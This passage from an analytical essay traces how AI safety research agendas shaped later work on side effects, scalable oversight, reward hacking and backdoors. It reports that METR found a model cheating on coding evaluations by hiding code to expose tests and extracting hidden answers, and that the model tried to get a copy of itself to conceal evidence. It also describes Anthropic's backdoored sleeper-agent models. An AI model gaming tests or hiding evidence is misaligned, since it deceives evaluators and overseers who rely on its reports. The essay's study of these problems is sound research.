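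| Topic | Papers, 2020–25 | Share | Closest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 2026 Singapore text, with reservations |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | 2021 list, under robustness |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 2021 list, under alignment |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | 2021 list, under robustness |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 2016 list |
| Agent foundations (theory of rational agents) | 37 | 1.7% | 2015 priorities, long-term research |
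| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11 | 0.5% | 2021 list; both Singapore texts |

Interpretability is the largest topic, although it isn't one of the five problems on the best-known list, from 2016. It grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, counting a few papers on monitoring. Scalable oversight is on the list but still accounts for only about one safety paper in twenty.

Red-teaming is a better match, because the 2021 list had asked for work on less subtle attacks. Much of the later research studies prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. But Silva links the growth of red-teaming to the deployment of chat models, and companies whose products were being manipulated could see the problem without the list. Hendrycks and colleagues had also given resistance to attack their lowest rating for neglect, so if researchers had been following the ratings closely, other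 areas should have grown instead.

Shares can also mislead. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva writes that it "almost disappeared", but the number of papers rose from six to seven or eight. Its share fell because other researchers had joined the field and were working on different things, not because its own researchers had left. The drop is therefore not evidence that the field had rejected the long-term research in the 2015 priorities.

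The topics that the Singapore drafters stressed are almost absent from the papers studied. Tests for dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy systems, research on deception by AI and research on biological risks together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%. The Consensus appeared too late to affect most of the 2,182 papers, so the low share doesn't count against it. Some work on these topics also appears in company reports, which the study didn't cover. The 28 papers are more useful as a baseline, because a clear rise from 2026 onwards would at least be consistent with the Consensus having an effect.

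It still wouldn't prove one, since the incidents that made some of the 2026 priorities urgent would also attract researchers who had never read the agenda.

A match can also arise because a list's authors describe work they already do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers (unusual or corrupted data), followed by a lack of monitoring. These look like the first two areas of the 2021 list, robustness and monitoring, but Hendrycks had helped write both of the review's example papers on noise and outliers years before the list. One presents a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs and the other a test of robustness to corrupted images, and the review picked them by citation count. Searching for "robust" would also have brought in many papers of this kind, whether or not anyone had called for them.

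### When the lists decide what counts as safety research

Anyone who counts safety papers needs a definition of safety, and some researchers have taken theirs from the documents compared here. This is circular because a study that uses a list to select papers will tend to find that the field works on the list's problems.

Silva shows how much the choice of definition matters by comparing the results with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, whose broader definition follows the 2021 list. It includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and all work on explaining AI decisions. Silva's collection contained 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. In a first pass, Silva classified 27.3% of them as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics.

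Silva's own definition draws on company safety policies, the Singapore Consensus and a research agenda from Anthropic. Silva adapted the subfields from the last two. Work on how narrow image-recognition models cope with unusual conditions is classified as reliability, so much of what the 2016 list called distributional shift isn't counted as safety research. This partly explains the low share of papers on the 2016 problems.

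Silva adopted the narrow definition to criticise it. Silva mainly argues that AI safety, as companies and research agendas define it, leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Silva acknowledges that this is "partly true by construction", since the definition sends most research on social bias to ethics. Silva therefore also examines the words authors use for racial harm, however their papers were classified. Only 3 of 254 abstracts that focus on race describe the harm in terms of safety. A study of the lists' influence could use a similar check, for instance by grouping papers by the experiments they report before comparing the groups with any list.

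*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* is a clearer case of circularity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,775 AI ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conferences of its own, so they started with the collection from their 2025 review and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They identified these sources from earlier surveys, including the 2016 list, and ended up with 1,780 safety papers. If the earlier collection was the review's 383 papers, nearly four-fifths of the total came from the added sources.

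They then examined which concerns were mostly exclusive to safety research. These included unsafe exploration and tampering with an agent's reward signal, which closely resemble two of the five problems on the 2016 list. This may describe the field accurately, but it isn't independent evidence that the list shaped the field, because the list helped decide whose papers were in the sample. The people Amodei and colleagues mentioned in 2016 were probably already working on related problems.

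The method may also have affected the study's main result, that 95.4% of the papers barely engage with the other field or with the tensions between the two. Collecting one side from known safety laboratories and the other from ethics conferences probably makes the fields look further apart than they are, because researchers who work on both are easier to miss. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had few alternatives, and using several surveys made them less dependent on any single one.

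This circularity complicates a study of influence, but it is also a form of influence. A student or funder learning what AI safety consists of may well start with a survey, and the survey's boundaries may come from a list the reader has never seen. Both kinds of document now have this role. The 2016 list helped determine whose papers were included, and the 2021 list supplied a definition. The Singapore Consensus supplied part of a classification within about a year and a half of its publication, long before it could have had much visible effect on experiments.

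## What became of particular problems

Publication counts can show that a topic grew, but not where researchers found their problems. Tracing individual problems from a document into later research helps establish this, by checking who did the work, whether they credit the document, and whether anyone had started on the problem before the document appeared.

### Side effects

Researchers had worried about side effects long before Amodei and colleagues listed the problem in 2016. In 1994 Weld and Etzioni wrote about software that avoids doing harm, and in 2012 Stuart Armstrong published an appeal for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact". Amodei and colleagues cite both. The Future of Life Institute also lists a project on planning systems that cannot "distinguish between good and bad side effects" among those funded in 2015 by the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

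The 2016 list added the example of the vase, several ideas for a general penalty, and a proposal for a toy environment. Researchers at DeepMind built such environments within about a year and a half. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small games played on a grid, each testing for one kind of unsafe behaviour. It credits Amodei and colleagues for the example of the box and the vase. In the side-effects game, which resembles the puzzle game Sokoban, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The quickest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent could still move it. Getting the box stuck doesn't affect the agent's reward, but it does affect a second score that the agent never sees.

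DeepMind researchers then worked on the penalty itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), with Victoria Krakovna as first author, starts from a flaw in an obvious version, which penalizes the agent if it can no longer restore its surroundings to the state they would have been in without it. In a room with two vases, breaking one makes that impossible and brings the penalty to its maximum, so breaking the other adds no further penalty.

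Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states of the room the agent has made unreachable. In a simplified version, two whole vases allow four states, since each vase can be whole or broken. After one breaks, two states are reachable, and the penalty is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. After both break, one is reachable, and the penalty rises to 0.75, so breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, generalised this in 2019 with a penalty based on how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

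Both penalties work best with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment, not with having done nothing since the start. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) continues this work and also cites the 2016 list.

Other researchers credit the list less. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) calls the problem "well known" and refers readers to four works from 2012 to 2018, but not to the list. One of the four is Krakovna's paper, so the list may have reached these researchers second-hand.

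The work seems to have slowed after about 2020, probably in part because researchers turned from agents in toy environments to language models, for which it is harder to define the reachable states or what doing nothing would mean. The method also needs much more computation as the number of objects grows, since two vases have four possible states and thirty have more than a billion.

The list probably influenced what people worked on for a few years. The problem had little earlier literature, the first test environments resembled the proposed experiment, and the researchers said they had taken the example from the list. But the 2018 paper's opening sentence credits the problem to both the list and an agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which calls for "impact measures".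 Without the list, some of the same researchers might have started from the MIRI agenda.

### Scalable oversight

The people who wrote the list also did much of the early work on scalable oversight. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, with four colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the agent trains on these scores instead of a hand-written reward. If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model puts the chance that the person prefers the first at e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. The model adjusts its scores when its predictions are wrong.

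People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The tests used Atari games and simulated robot locomotion, which the list had recommended as the next steps after pole-balancing. Few later papers follow any of these documents so closely. Researchers then applied the same method to language models, and it became a standard part of training chatbots.

The 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues may be the most consequential research connected with any of the documents, but it is weak evidence that the list influenced anyone. Christiano had already proposed closely related work in his 2015 grant application and in an informal essay, so they would probably have written the paper without the list.

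Much the same is true of debate, which Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 with Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which won, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In their first experiment, an image classifier judged in place of a person. It identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. Amodei and colleagues had thanked Irving, among others, for helpful discussions in 2016.

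By 2025, people with no such connection were using the name. The MIT research that the Singapore drafters cite as an example measures how well weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger system led by 400 points on the Elo scale (in chess, a lead that means winning about ten games in eleven), oversight succeeded about half the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in the other three games. One of the researchers was Max Tegmark, who had helped draft the 2015 priorities and was now working on a problem under the small team's name for it.

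The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. In 2016 the difficulty was mainly time, since a person could judge the cleaning robot's work but couldn't do so every evening. The MIT group and the 2026 Singapore text focus more on systems that outperform their supervisors. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, had already raised this difficulty in a 2015 grant summary, so current research is arguably closer to his earlier proposal than to the list.

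### Reward hacking

The list's general idea of reward hacking also had precedents. Amodei and colleagues present it as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. Taylor and colleagues point to a simple game-playing program, created by Tom Murphy in 2013, that paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused.

Amodei, who co-wrote the list, also co-wrote the best-known later example, a December 2016 post for OpenAI with Jack Clark about a boat race. Hendrycks and colleagues used the boat race again in 2021. Other researchers collected similar cases under different names, such as "specification gaming" at DeepMind and "proxy gaming" in the 2021 list.

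For several years, most examples of reward hacking still came from games. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) looked through 92 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The case it describes that best fits reward hacking is a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players. Amodei and colleagues had explained this by suggesting that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated before it could hack its reward dangerously, which would also explain why the problem had received little study and why it would become more important.

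A recent evaluation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, supports that prediction. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

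METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

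| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. An example with invented numbers shows how the treatment of cheating can change the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 40-hour tasks, succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds in 30% of attempts, so its horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating leaves three successes in six, or 50%, but from fewer attempts. In METR's case, excluding them removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is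 why the interval for the middle figure extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to unclear instructions. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

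METR neither cites the 2016 list nor uses the term "reward hacking". It didn't need a research agenda to find the problem, because cheating was ruining its measurements. It isn't completely independent of the list, though, since it began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, co-wrote the list.

The case is better evidence that the listed problem was important than that the list got people to work on it. It also shows that the proposed defences have done little to resolve the problem. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire. METR has a similar worry about monitoring. It might become more concerned if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal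 evidence.

### Backdoors and anomaly detection

Both monitoring problems considered here were active fields before the 2021 list. Researchers had demonstrated backdoors in neural networks by 2017, and in 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, began a programme to detect them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves name three established lines of research on anomaly detection.

Two projects funded after Puerto Rico had also worked on similar problems. Thomas Dietterich's group worked on detecting anomalies so that a system would behave cautiously when it met something unfamiliar, and in 2016 published a paper on finding rare patterns. The other project aimed to make systems recognise their own failures while running. The same programme also produced a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang on estimating a model's error rate without knowing the correct answers. Steinhardt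 then helped write both problem lists. The small team's interest in failure detection therefore came partly through work funded by money raised at the convened meeting, though Steinhardt may well have worked on the problem anyway.

The 2021 list added a more demanding version of each problem. For anomaly detection, it calls for a low rate of false alarms as well as a high rate of detection, because people who receive too many alarms stop paying attention. When anomalies are rare, a detector that looks excellent in a laboratory test can be nearly useless to an operator. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalies but also flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real.

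The backdoor contest that the list proposed soon took place. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, in 2022. That year he and colleagues ran the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, with $50,000 in prizes. Some entrants tried to tell which networks had backdoors, and others tried to plant backdoors that nobody would notice. A second edition in 2023 moved to language models.

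The center also used the list's headings as a rough curriculum. Its online course, *Intro to ML Safety*, follows the four areas, as did a workshop at the same 2022 conference, which offered another $100,000 in prizes. A later competition for new safety tests, SafeBench, offered $250,000 under four headings, the first three of which were robustness, monitoring and alignment. The lead author's organisation thus supported the list, as a host government supports the Singapore Consensus.

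It is hard to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the money. A student who entered the contest for the prize would probably have entered even if Hendrycks had never published the list, and researchers can relabel existing work for a workshop prize as easily as for a grant. But most of the entrants had not written the list, and the course gave newcomers a reason to think of the field in these four parts.

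Some of the most prominent later research on backdoors involved none of the four people who wrote the 2021 list. In January 2024 a large team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Hubinger's team was mainly interested in models that might deceive their developers, a concern with its own history in the field, so the list may have had little influence on the team's work.

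### Verification and value learning

Verification was one of the main headings in the 2015 priorities, and the Future of Life Institute funded several projects on it. André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon and his students improved KeYmaera X, a program that helps engineers prove that a software-controlled machine, such as a car or an aircraft, will stay within safe limits. Another team planned to write software for reasoning about probabilities, along with a formal proof that the software was correct. A third wanted probabilistic methods that give a guarantee of their accuracy with each answer.

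Platzer had been building such provers since about 2008, and the 2016 list already mentions a successful effort to verify the collision avoidance system for American aircraft. The grants paid for more work in a field that was already healthy. The harder question was whether proofs could cover systems that learn. Amodei and colleagues thought proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning.

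The programme's own grantees disagreed about whether self-modifying systems should rely on proofs. One project planned to build toy agents that use proofs to decide whether to modify themselves. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, said the proof-based approach suffered from "inherent paradoxes" and proposed to test self-modifying systems through experience instead. Both could claim to be following the priorities. Funding for an agenda broad enough to support opposite methods can help a field grow without giving it much direction.

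Two of the three drafters, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, returned to the subject in 2024, when they helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper proposes combining a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a system against both. This proposal closely resembles the 2015 description of verification.

Value learning, in which a machine works out what people want instead of following a fixed objective, followed a similar course at Berkeley. Russell's 2015 grant supported a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had helped to introduce around 2000 that infers a person's goals from her behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot share a reward but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

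A companion paper applied the idea to an off switch. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot first gives her the chance to switch it off, and she does so only when the action would be harmful, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. So a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let her stop it, as long as she judges correctly.

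This research reached the 2016 list almost immediately. Amodei and colleagues cite both papers in their discussion of side effects, as one way to keep an agent from harming other people's interests. The convened programme funded one of the solutions the list considers, though it did not supply the problem.

In spring 2016 Russell, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths taught a graduate course at Berkeley called "Human-Compatible AI", and later that year Russell founded a research centre of the same name. So value learning at Berkeley grew out of a convened agenda that Russell had helped draft. It grew within a programme that funded him to extend a method he had helped invent.

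### Little to trace from Singapore yet

The Singapore Conference on AI published the first Consensus on 8 May 2025, 17 months ago. A doctoral student who took a topic from it that summer would still have most of her thesis to write. The second text has been out for only a few months. The second meeting was meant to identify new priorities and advance international collaboration, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The page mentions no project that began because of the first text.

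The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which publishes *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, ran two practical exercises on data leaks. In one, it worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents leaked sensitive data during 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work. In the other, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make applications leak data in English and regional languages.

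The institute's summaries of these exercises don't credit the Consensus. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* presents the work alongside the new Consensus and its companion report on agents, which suggests a shared programme but doesn't show that one led to the other. Singapore also held its first challenge of this kind in late 2024, before either meeting.

The joint test's main finding is that an agent can complete a task correctly and still mishandle data along the way, so checking the result alone isn't enough. This is an example of the side-effects problem, the first on the small team's 2016 list, in which an agent moves a box across a room but breaks a vase on the way. The institutes treat the finding as a data-security problem. Researchers may be returning to the neglected side-effects problem because companies have begun giving agents access to private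 files, whether or not anyone involved has read the list.

### MIRI's agendas: small teams with less uptake

A small number of authors is not enough to make an agenda influential. MIRI's two agendas also had few authors, but they had less influence than the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the first in 2014. It discusses how to specify values and how to make systems tolerate their designers' errors, but much of it is about "highly reliable agent design", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should work. Four authors wrote the second in 2016, soon after the list by Amodei and colleagues.

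The second agenda is the more useful comparison because it overlaps so much with that list.

| Topic in MIRI's 2016 agenda | Closest problem on the 2016 list |
|---|---|
| Noticing when training data leave the right answer unclear | Distributional shift |
| Getting a system to help its overseer assess it | Scalable oversight |
| Goals about the world rather than about sensor readings | Reward hacking |
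| Impact measures | Side effects |
| Imitating people reliably | none |
| Concepts that exclude odd cases | none |
| Achieving a goal without "trying too hard" | none |
| Removing incentives to deceive or gather resources | none |

Taylor and colleagues say the technical challenge in the first row is the same in both documents. They also say conversations with Christiano inspired some of their topics, and Amodei and colleagues thank Jessica Taylor for her comments. The two teams had been talking, so they started from some of the same ideas in the same year.

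MIRI's agendas also influenced later research, but more narrowly. The 2018 paper on side effects cites MIRI's second agenda alongside the 2016 list. Williams and Yampolskiy call the 2016 list a "landmark paper" and repeat its five problem names, but they also mention "reliability, error tolerance, value specification", the three parts of MIRI's 2014 agenda. MIRI's own researchers followed up with technical results, including Taylor's work on systems that limit how hard they pursue a goal and a theory for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Even so, research on the theory of rational agents has remained a very small part of the field.

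Attendance at MIRI's 2016 workshops, which the Future of Life Institute helped fund, suggests which parts attracted outsiders. At a workshop on making AI systems transparent, 15 of the 20 listed participants came from other organisations, including Google, Oregon State University and IBM. At one on specifying preferences, 17 of 19 did. At an August workshop on MIRI's agent foundations research, two of nine did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since MIRI organised the last workshop for its staff and regular collaborators. But MIRI could evidently attract outside researchers when the subject was closer to their existing work.

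Some of those visitors later did work that helped make the 2016 list look influential. Krakovna attended the transparency workshop, and Jan Leike and Tom Everitt attended the one on preferences. All three helped write the 2017 gridworld tests, and Leike also worked on learning from human preferences. Any of them might have learned of these problems from MIRI, from the list, or from colleagues who knew both.

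MIRI's second agenda also lost most of its team. By the end of 2017, Taylor and two of her three co-authors had left the institute or turned to other work, and MIRI was concentrating on other research. No outside group was large enough to continue the whole agenda.

Differences between the texts may explain much of the gap. Taylor and colleagues call the list by Amodei and colleagues "more concrete" than their own and say that they themselves spend more time on entirely new research directions. They also want very strong guarantees, such as that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. That is a reasonable standard for a machine that could cause a catastrophe, but a student can't test within a semester whether she has met it, while she can get a result from the vase experiment within days.

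But the authors' employers differed too. A machine-learning student in 2016 had more reason to read a paper from Google Brain and OpenAI than one from a small non-profit that most of her professors did not know. A single pair of documents can't show whether the concrete experiments or the famous laboratories mattered more. It does rule out the claim that small-team authorship alone explains an agenda's influence, since two small teams wrote agendas with overlapping topics and a common source of ideas, and the two had very different receptions.

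### Did the authors only announce their own plans?

The 2016 list may have changed nothing, if its authors simply published their plans and then carried them out. In that case, most of the later work should be theirs. Ten prominent pieces of follow-up work allow a rough check: for side effects, the gridworlds and four papers; for oversight, human preferences, debate and the MIT study; and for reward hacking, the boat race and METR's evaluation. The table counts each once, in the first column that applies.

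| Problem | With an author of the list | With someone the list thanks | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Scalable oversight | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Seven of the ten teams included none of the list's six authors. The five teams that worked on side effects also included none of them, so the sceptic's account, which rests on what those six were planning in 2016, fails there.

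Most of this work, though, came from people with ties to the list's authors. Krakovna, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, who worked on side effects at DeepMind, had all given detailed feedback on the list. Turner's co-authors included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom the list thanks for discussions and who had also worked on value learning with Russell. Only three of the ten come from outside this circle, or two if METR's origins in Christiano's organisation count as a tie. People who comment on a draft already care about the subject, and some of them may already have had their own plans to work on it.

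Ten works are too few for a percentage to mean much, and the selection probably favours the list's authors because their papers are well known. A proper test would take a random sample of papers that cite the list for each problem and sort their authors in the same way. The sample would probably include many more strangers, but also many more papers that cite the list only in passing.

The sceptic's objection applies to convened agendas as well. Russell helped draft the 2015 priorities and then led the Berkeley project on value learning, and he and Tegmark returned to verification nine years after the priorities were drafted. Singapore's government convened the meetings there and also runs the institute behind the joint test. Endorsement by a hundred people doesn't seem to have made the later work less dependent on the few who wrote or hosted the text.

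A list can still count as influential when its own authors take up its problems, if their work draws in other researchers. The 2017 paper on human preferences had six authors, four of whom had not written the list, though one of those four, Legg, had commented on it. If the list helped persuade DeepMind's researchers that this was a respectable subject for a joint project with OpenAI, it had some influence, even though Christiano already had the idea. Only the people involved could say whether it did.

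## Why one kind might steer research more: models and comparisons from other sciences

AI safety has too few research agendas to tell apart the possible reasons for their influence, such as concrete experiments and well-known authors. Research agendas in other sciences combine these features differently, and philosophers have modelled how researchers should divide their work.

### Five explanations that could be wrong

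| Possible explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A short list gives researchers a common point to gather on | Researchers ignore short lists as readily as long ones |
| A problem stated with an experiment is cheap to start | Researchers take up vague problems as quickly as precise ones |
| Authors who run research groups act on their own list | Lists by people able to do the work still go unanswered |
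| A convened text adds topics to win assent, and so directs less | Convened groups agree on a few priorities, and researchers follow them |
| A convened text brings legitimacy and money that a few authors cannot | No money follows convened texts, or it doesn't change what researchers do |

Several of these explanations could be true together. None depends strictly on the number of authors, since a hundred people could agree on a short list of experiments and three famous authors could attract a donor.

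### Why the best approach shouldn't get everyone

A document that everyone follows isn't necessarily good for a field. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can either study X-ray photographs or build models. Each chemist would sensibly pick the more promising method, but then nobody would try the other one, and the whole community would fail if the chosen method didn't work.

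Suppose 20 researchers can choose between approaches A and B, only one of which can work. With unlimited people, A would succeed 50% of the time and B 30%. Kitcher's simplest formula gives the chance of success with n people as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is that upper limit and k measures how quickly extra people help. With an invented value of 0.2 for k, the results are:

| People on A | People on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Overall chance |
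|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.1% | 0% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.0% | 16.5% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 9 | 44.5% | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 31.6% | 28.5% | 60.1% |

Putting everyone on A lowers the chance of success by about 20 percentage points compared with the best split. The twentieth person on A adds 0.2 points, while the first person on B would add 5.4.

A is the better approach in this example, so a very influential short list could do this kind of damage even if its authors had judged every problem correctly. Listing five unranked problems is less dangerous than naming a single favourite, but researchers could still neglect everything off the list. AI safety problems also aren't always alternatives to each other. Solving side effects wouldn't remove the need for oversight, so neglecting either would be harmful even if work on the other went well.

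To choose well, a researcher needs to know how much one more person would add. The 2021 list's neglect ratings help with this, as does O'Brien and colleagues' question about an extra $10 million, but a ranking by importance alone doesn't.

Researchers' ambition can correct some of the crowding. Suppose a prize goes to one person in the successful group, and each member has an equal chance of winning it. In the example, the researchers would settle at 14 on A and six on B, because nobody could then improve her chances by switching. The overall chance of success would be 67.9%, close to the best possible. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to defend science's habit of giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes findings will hold up when others repeat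 them, while the habit discourages repetition. Discouraging repetition is a serious drawback for safety methods that people will rely on.

Both models also assume that researchers know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped that assumption. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. They placed the researchers at random on a map and varied how far each could see. When researchers could see only about 37% of the map, most chose the easier project, and below about 13% nobody chose the harder one. A widely read survey of who is working on what could therefore improve the division of effort. Participants in a convened meeting are well placed to write one because they know many different parts of the field.

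Kitcher's other formula describes problems on which a few people achieve very little. Suppose eight people are enough to bring either approach to its upper limit. A researcher who leaves A for B on her own has a 1.3% chance of the prize, against 2.5% if she stays, so nobody leaves. But if a laboratory head moves four people together, each has a 3.75% chance. This helps explain why authors with research groups might matter so much, though a funder who pays for several projects at once could have the same effect.

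### Hilbert's problems and the million-dollar prizes

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented a set of unsolved problems at a congress in Paris. He chose all 23 problems on the published list himself, didn't rank them and offered no money. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven problems with a prize of $1 million for each. A small scientific board had chosen them after consulting other experts. Comparing the two lists is therefore a better test of money and institutional backing than of the number of authors.

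Mathematicians have solved many of Hilbert's problems fully or in part. His student Max Dehn solved the third almost immediately, which fits the idea that people close to a list's authors work on its problems. The tenth took until 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich, in Leningrad, completed a proof that three Americans had begun. None of the four had studied with Hilbert. The sixth, finding an axiomatic basis for physics, is so broad that people still disagree about what would count as a solution.

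Only one of the Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, was solved in the first 26 years, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Grigori Perelman, who solved it, built on a method from 1982 and refused the prize, so the money probably didn't draw him to the problem. The board chose very hard problems, so the slow progress doesn't show that the list lacked influence. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is on both lists. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the seven as among the hardest problems mathematicians were already working on, so they would have done much of this work without the list.

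In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. The company had proved one of the alternatives in the institute's official wording, one that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. According to Scientific American, this solved the problem as written, but not as many experts had understood it. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force.

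Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he developed with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it the next day, but the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

A million dollars matters little to companies of this size. They more likely wanted famous problems on which everyone would recognise success, and a short, precisely worded list supplied them. This somewhat supports the idea of a common point to gather on, although the Riemann hypothesis was famous before either list existed.

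### Patients' and clinicians' top tens

The James Lind Alliance, a British body founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and clinicians choose research priorities together. One reason for such work was a mismatch that researchers reported in 2000. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* recounts that most published studies of treatments for knee arthritis were drug trials, for which patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm.

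Each partnership collects questions through a survey, cuts them to a shortlist of 20 to 30, and agrees on a top ten at a workshop. The result is a short, ranked, convened agenda that usually has no budget of its own, so the partnerships are a good test of how much ranking can steer research without money.

For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people about 25 partnerships. None reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a priority. Researchers mostly used a partnership's top ten priorities to strengthen the case for studies they already planned, and some interviewees worried that applicants were fitting favourite projects under broad headings. Only three interviewees were researchers who had used a partnership's list without having been part of it, so the study could have missed people who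 did change course. But researchers outside AI safety evidently relabel planned work too.

Backing after publication seems to have mattered. The same person led partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection. A patient society supported the eczema partnership, but the cellulitis one had none and lost momentum. The wording of funding calls mattered too. One funder issued a call on a priority without consulting the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could design a study to answer it.

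*Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) compared a partnership's 23 priorities with 452 studies that 30 funders had supported since January 2020, at a total cost of £113 million. A study could match several priorities.

| Number on the list | Subject | Matching studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More effective and kinder treatments | 365 | £94.2 million |
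| 2 | Causes and prevention | 73 | £16.6 million |
| 3 | Psychological, practical and financial support | 8 | £0.7 million |
| 6 | A better experience in hospital | 0 | none |
| 12 | Side effects of treatment | 16 | £5.3 million |

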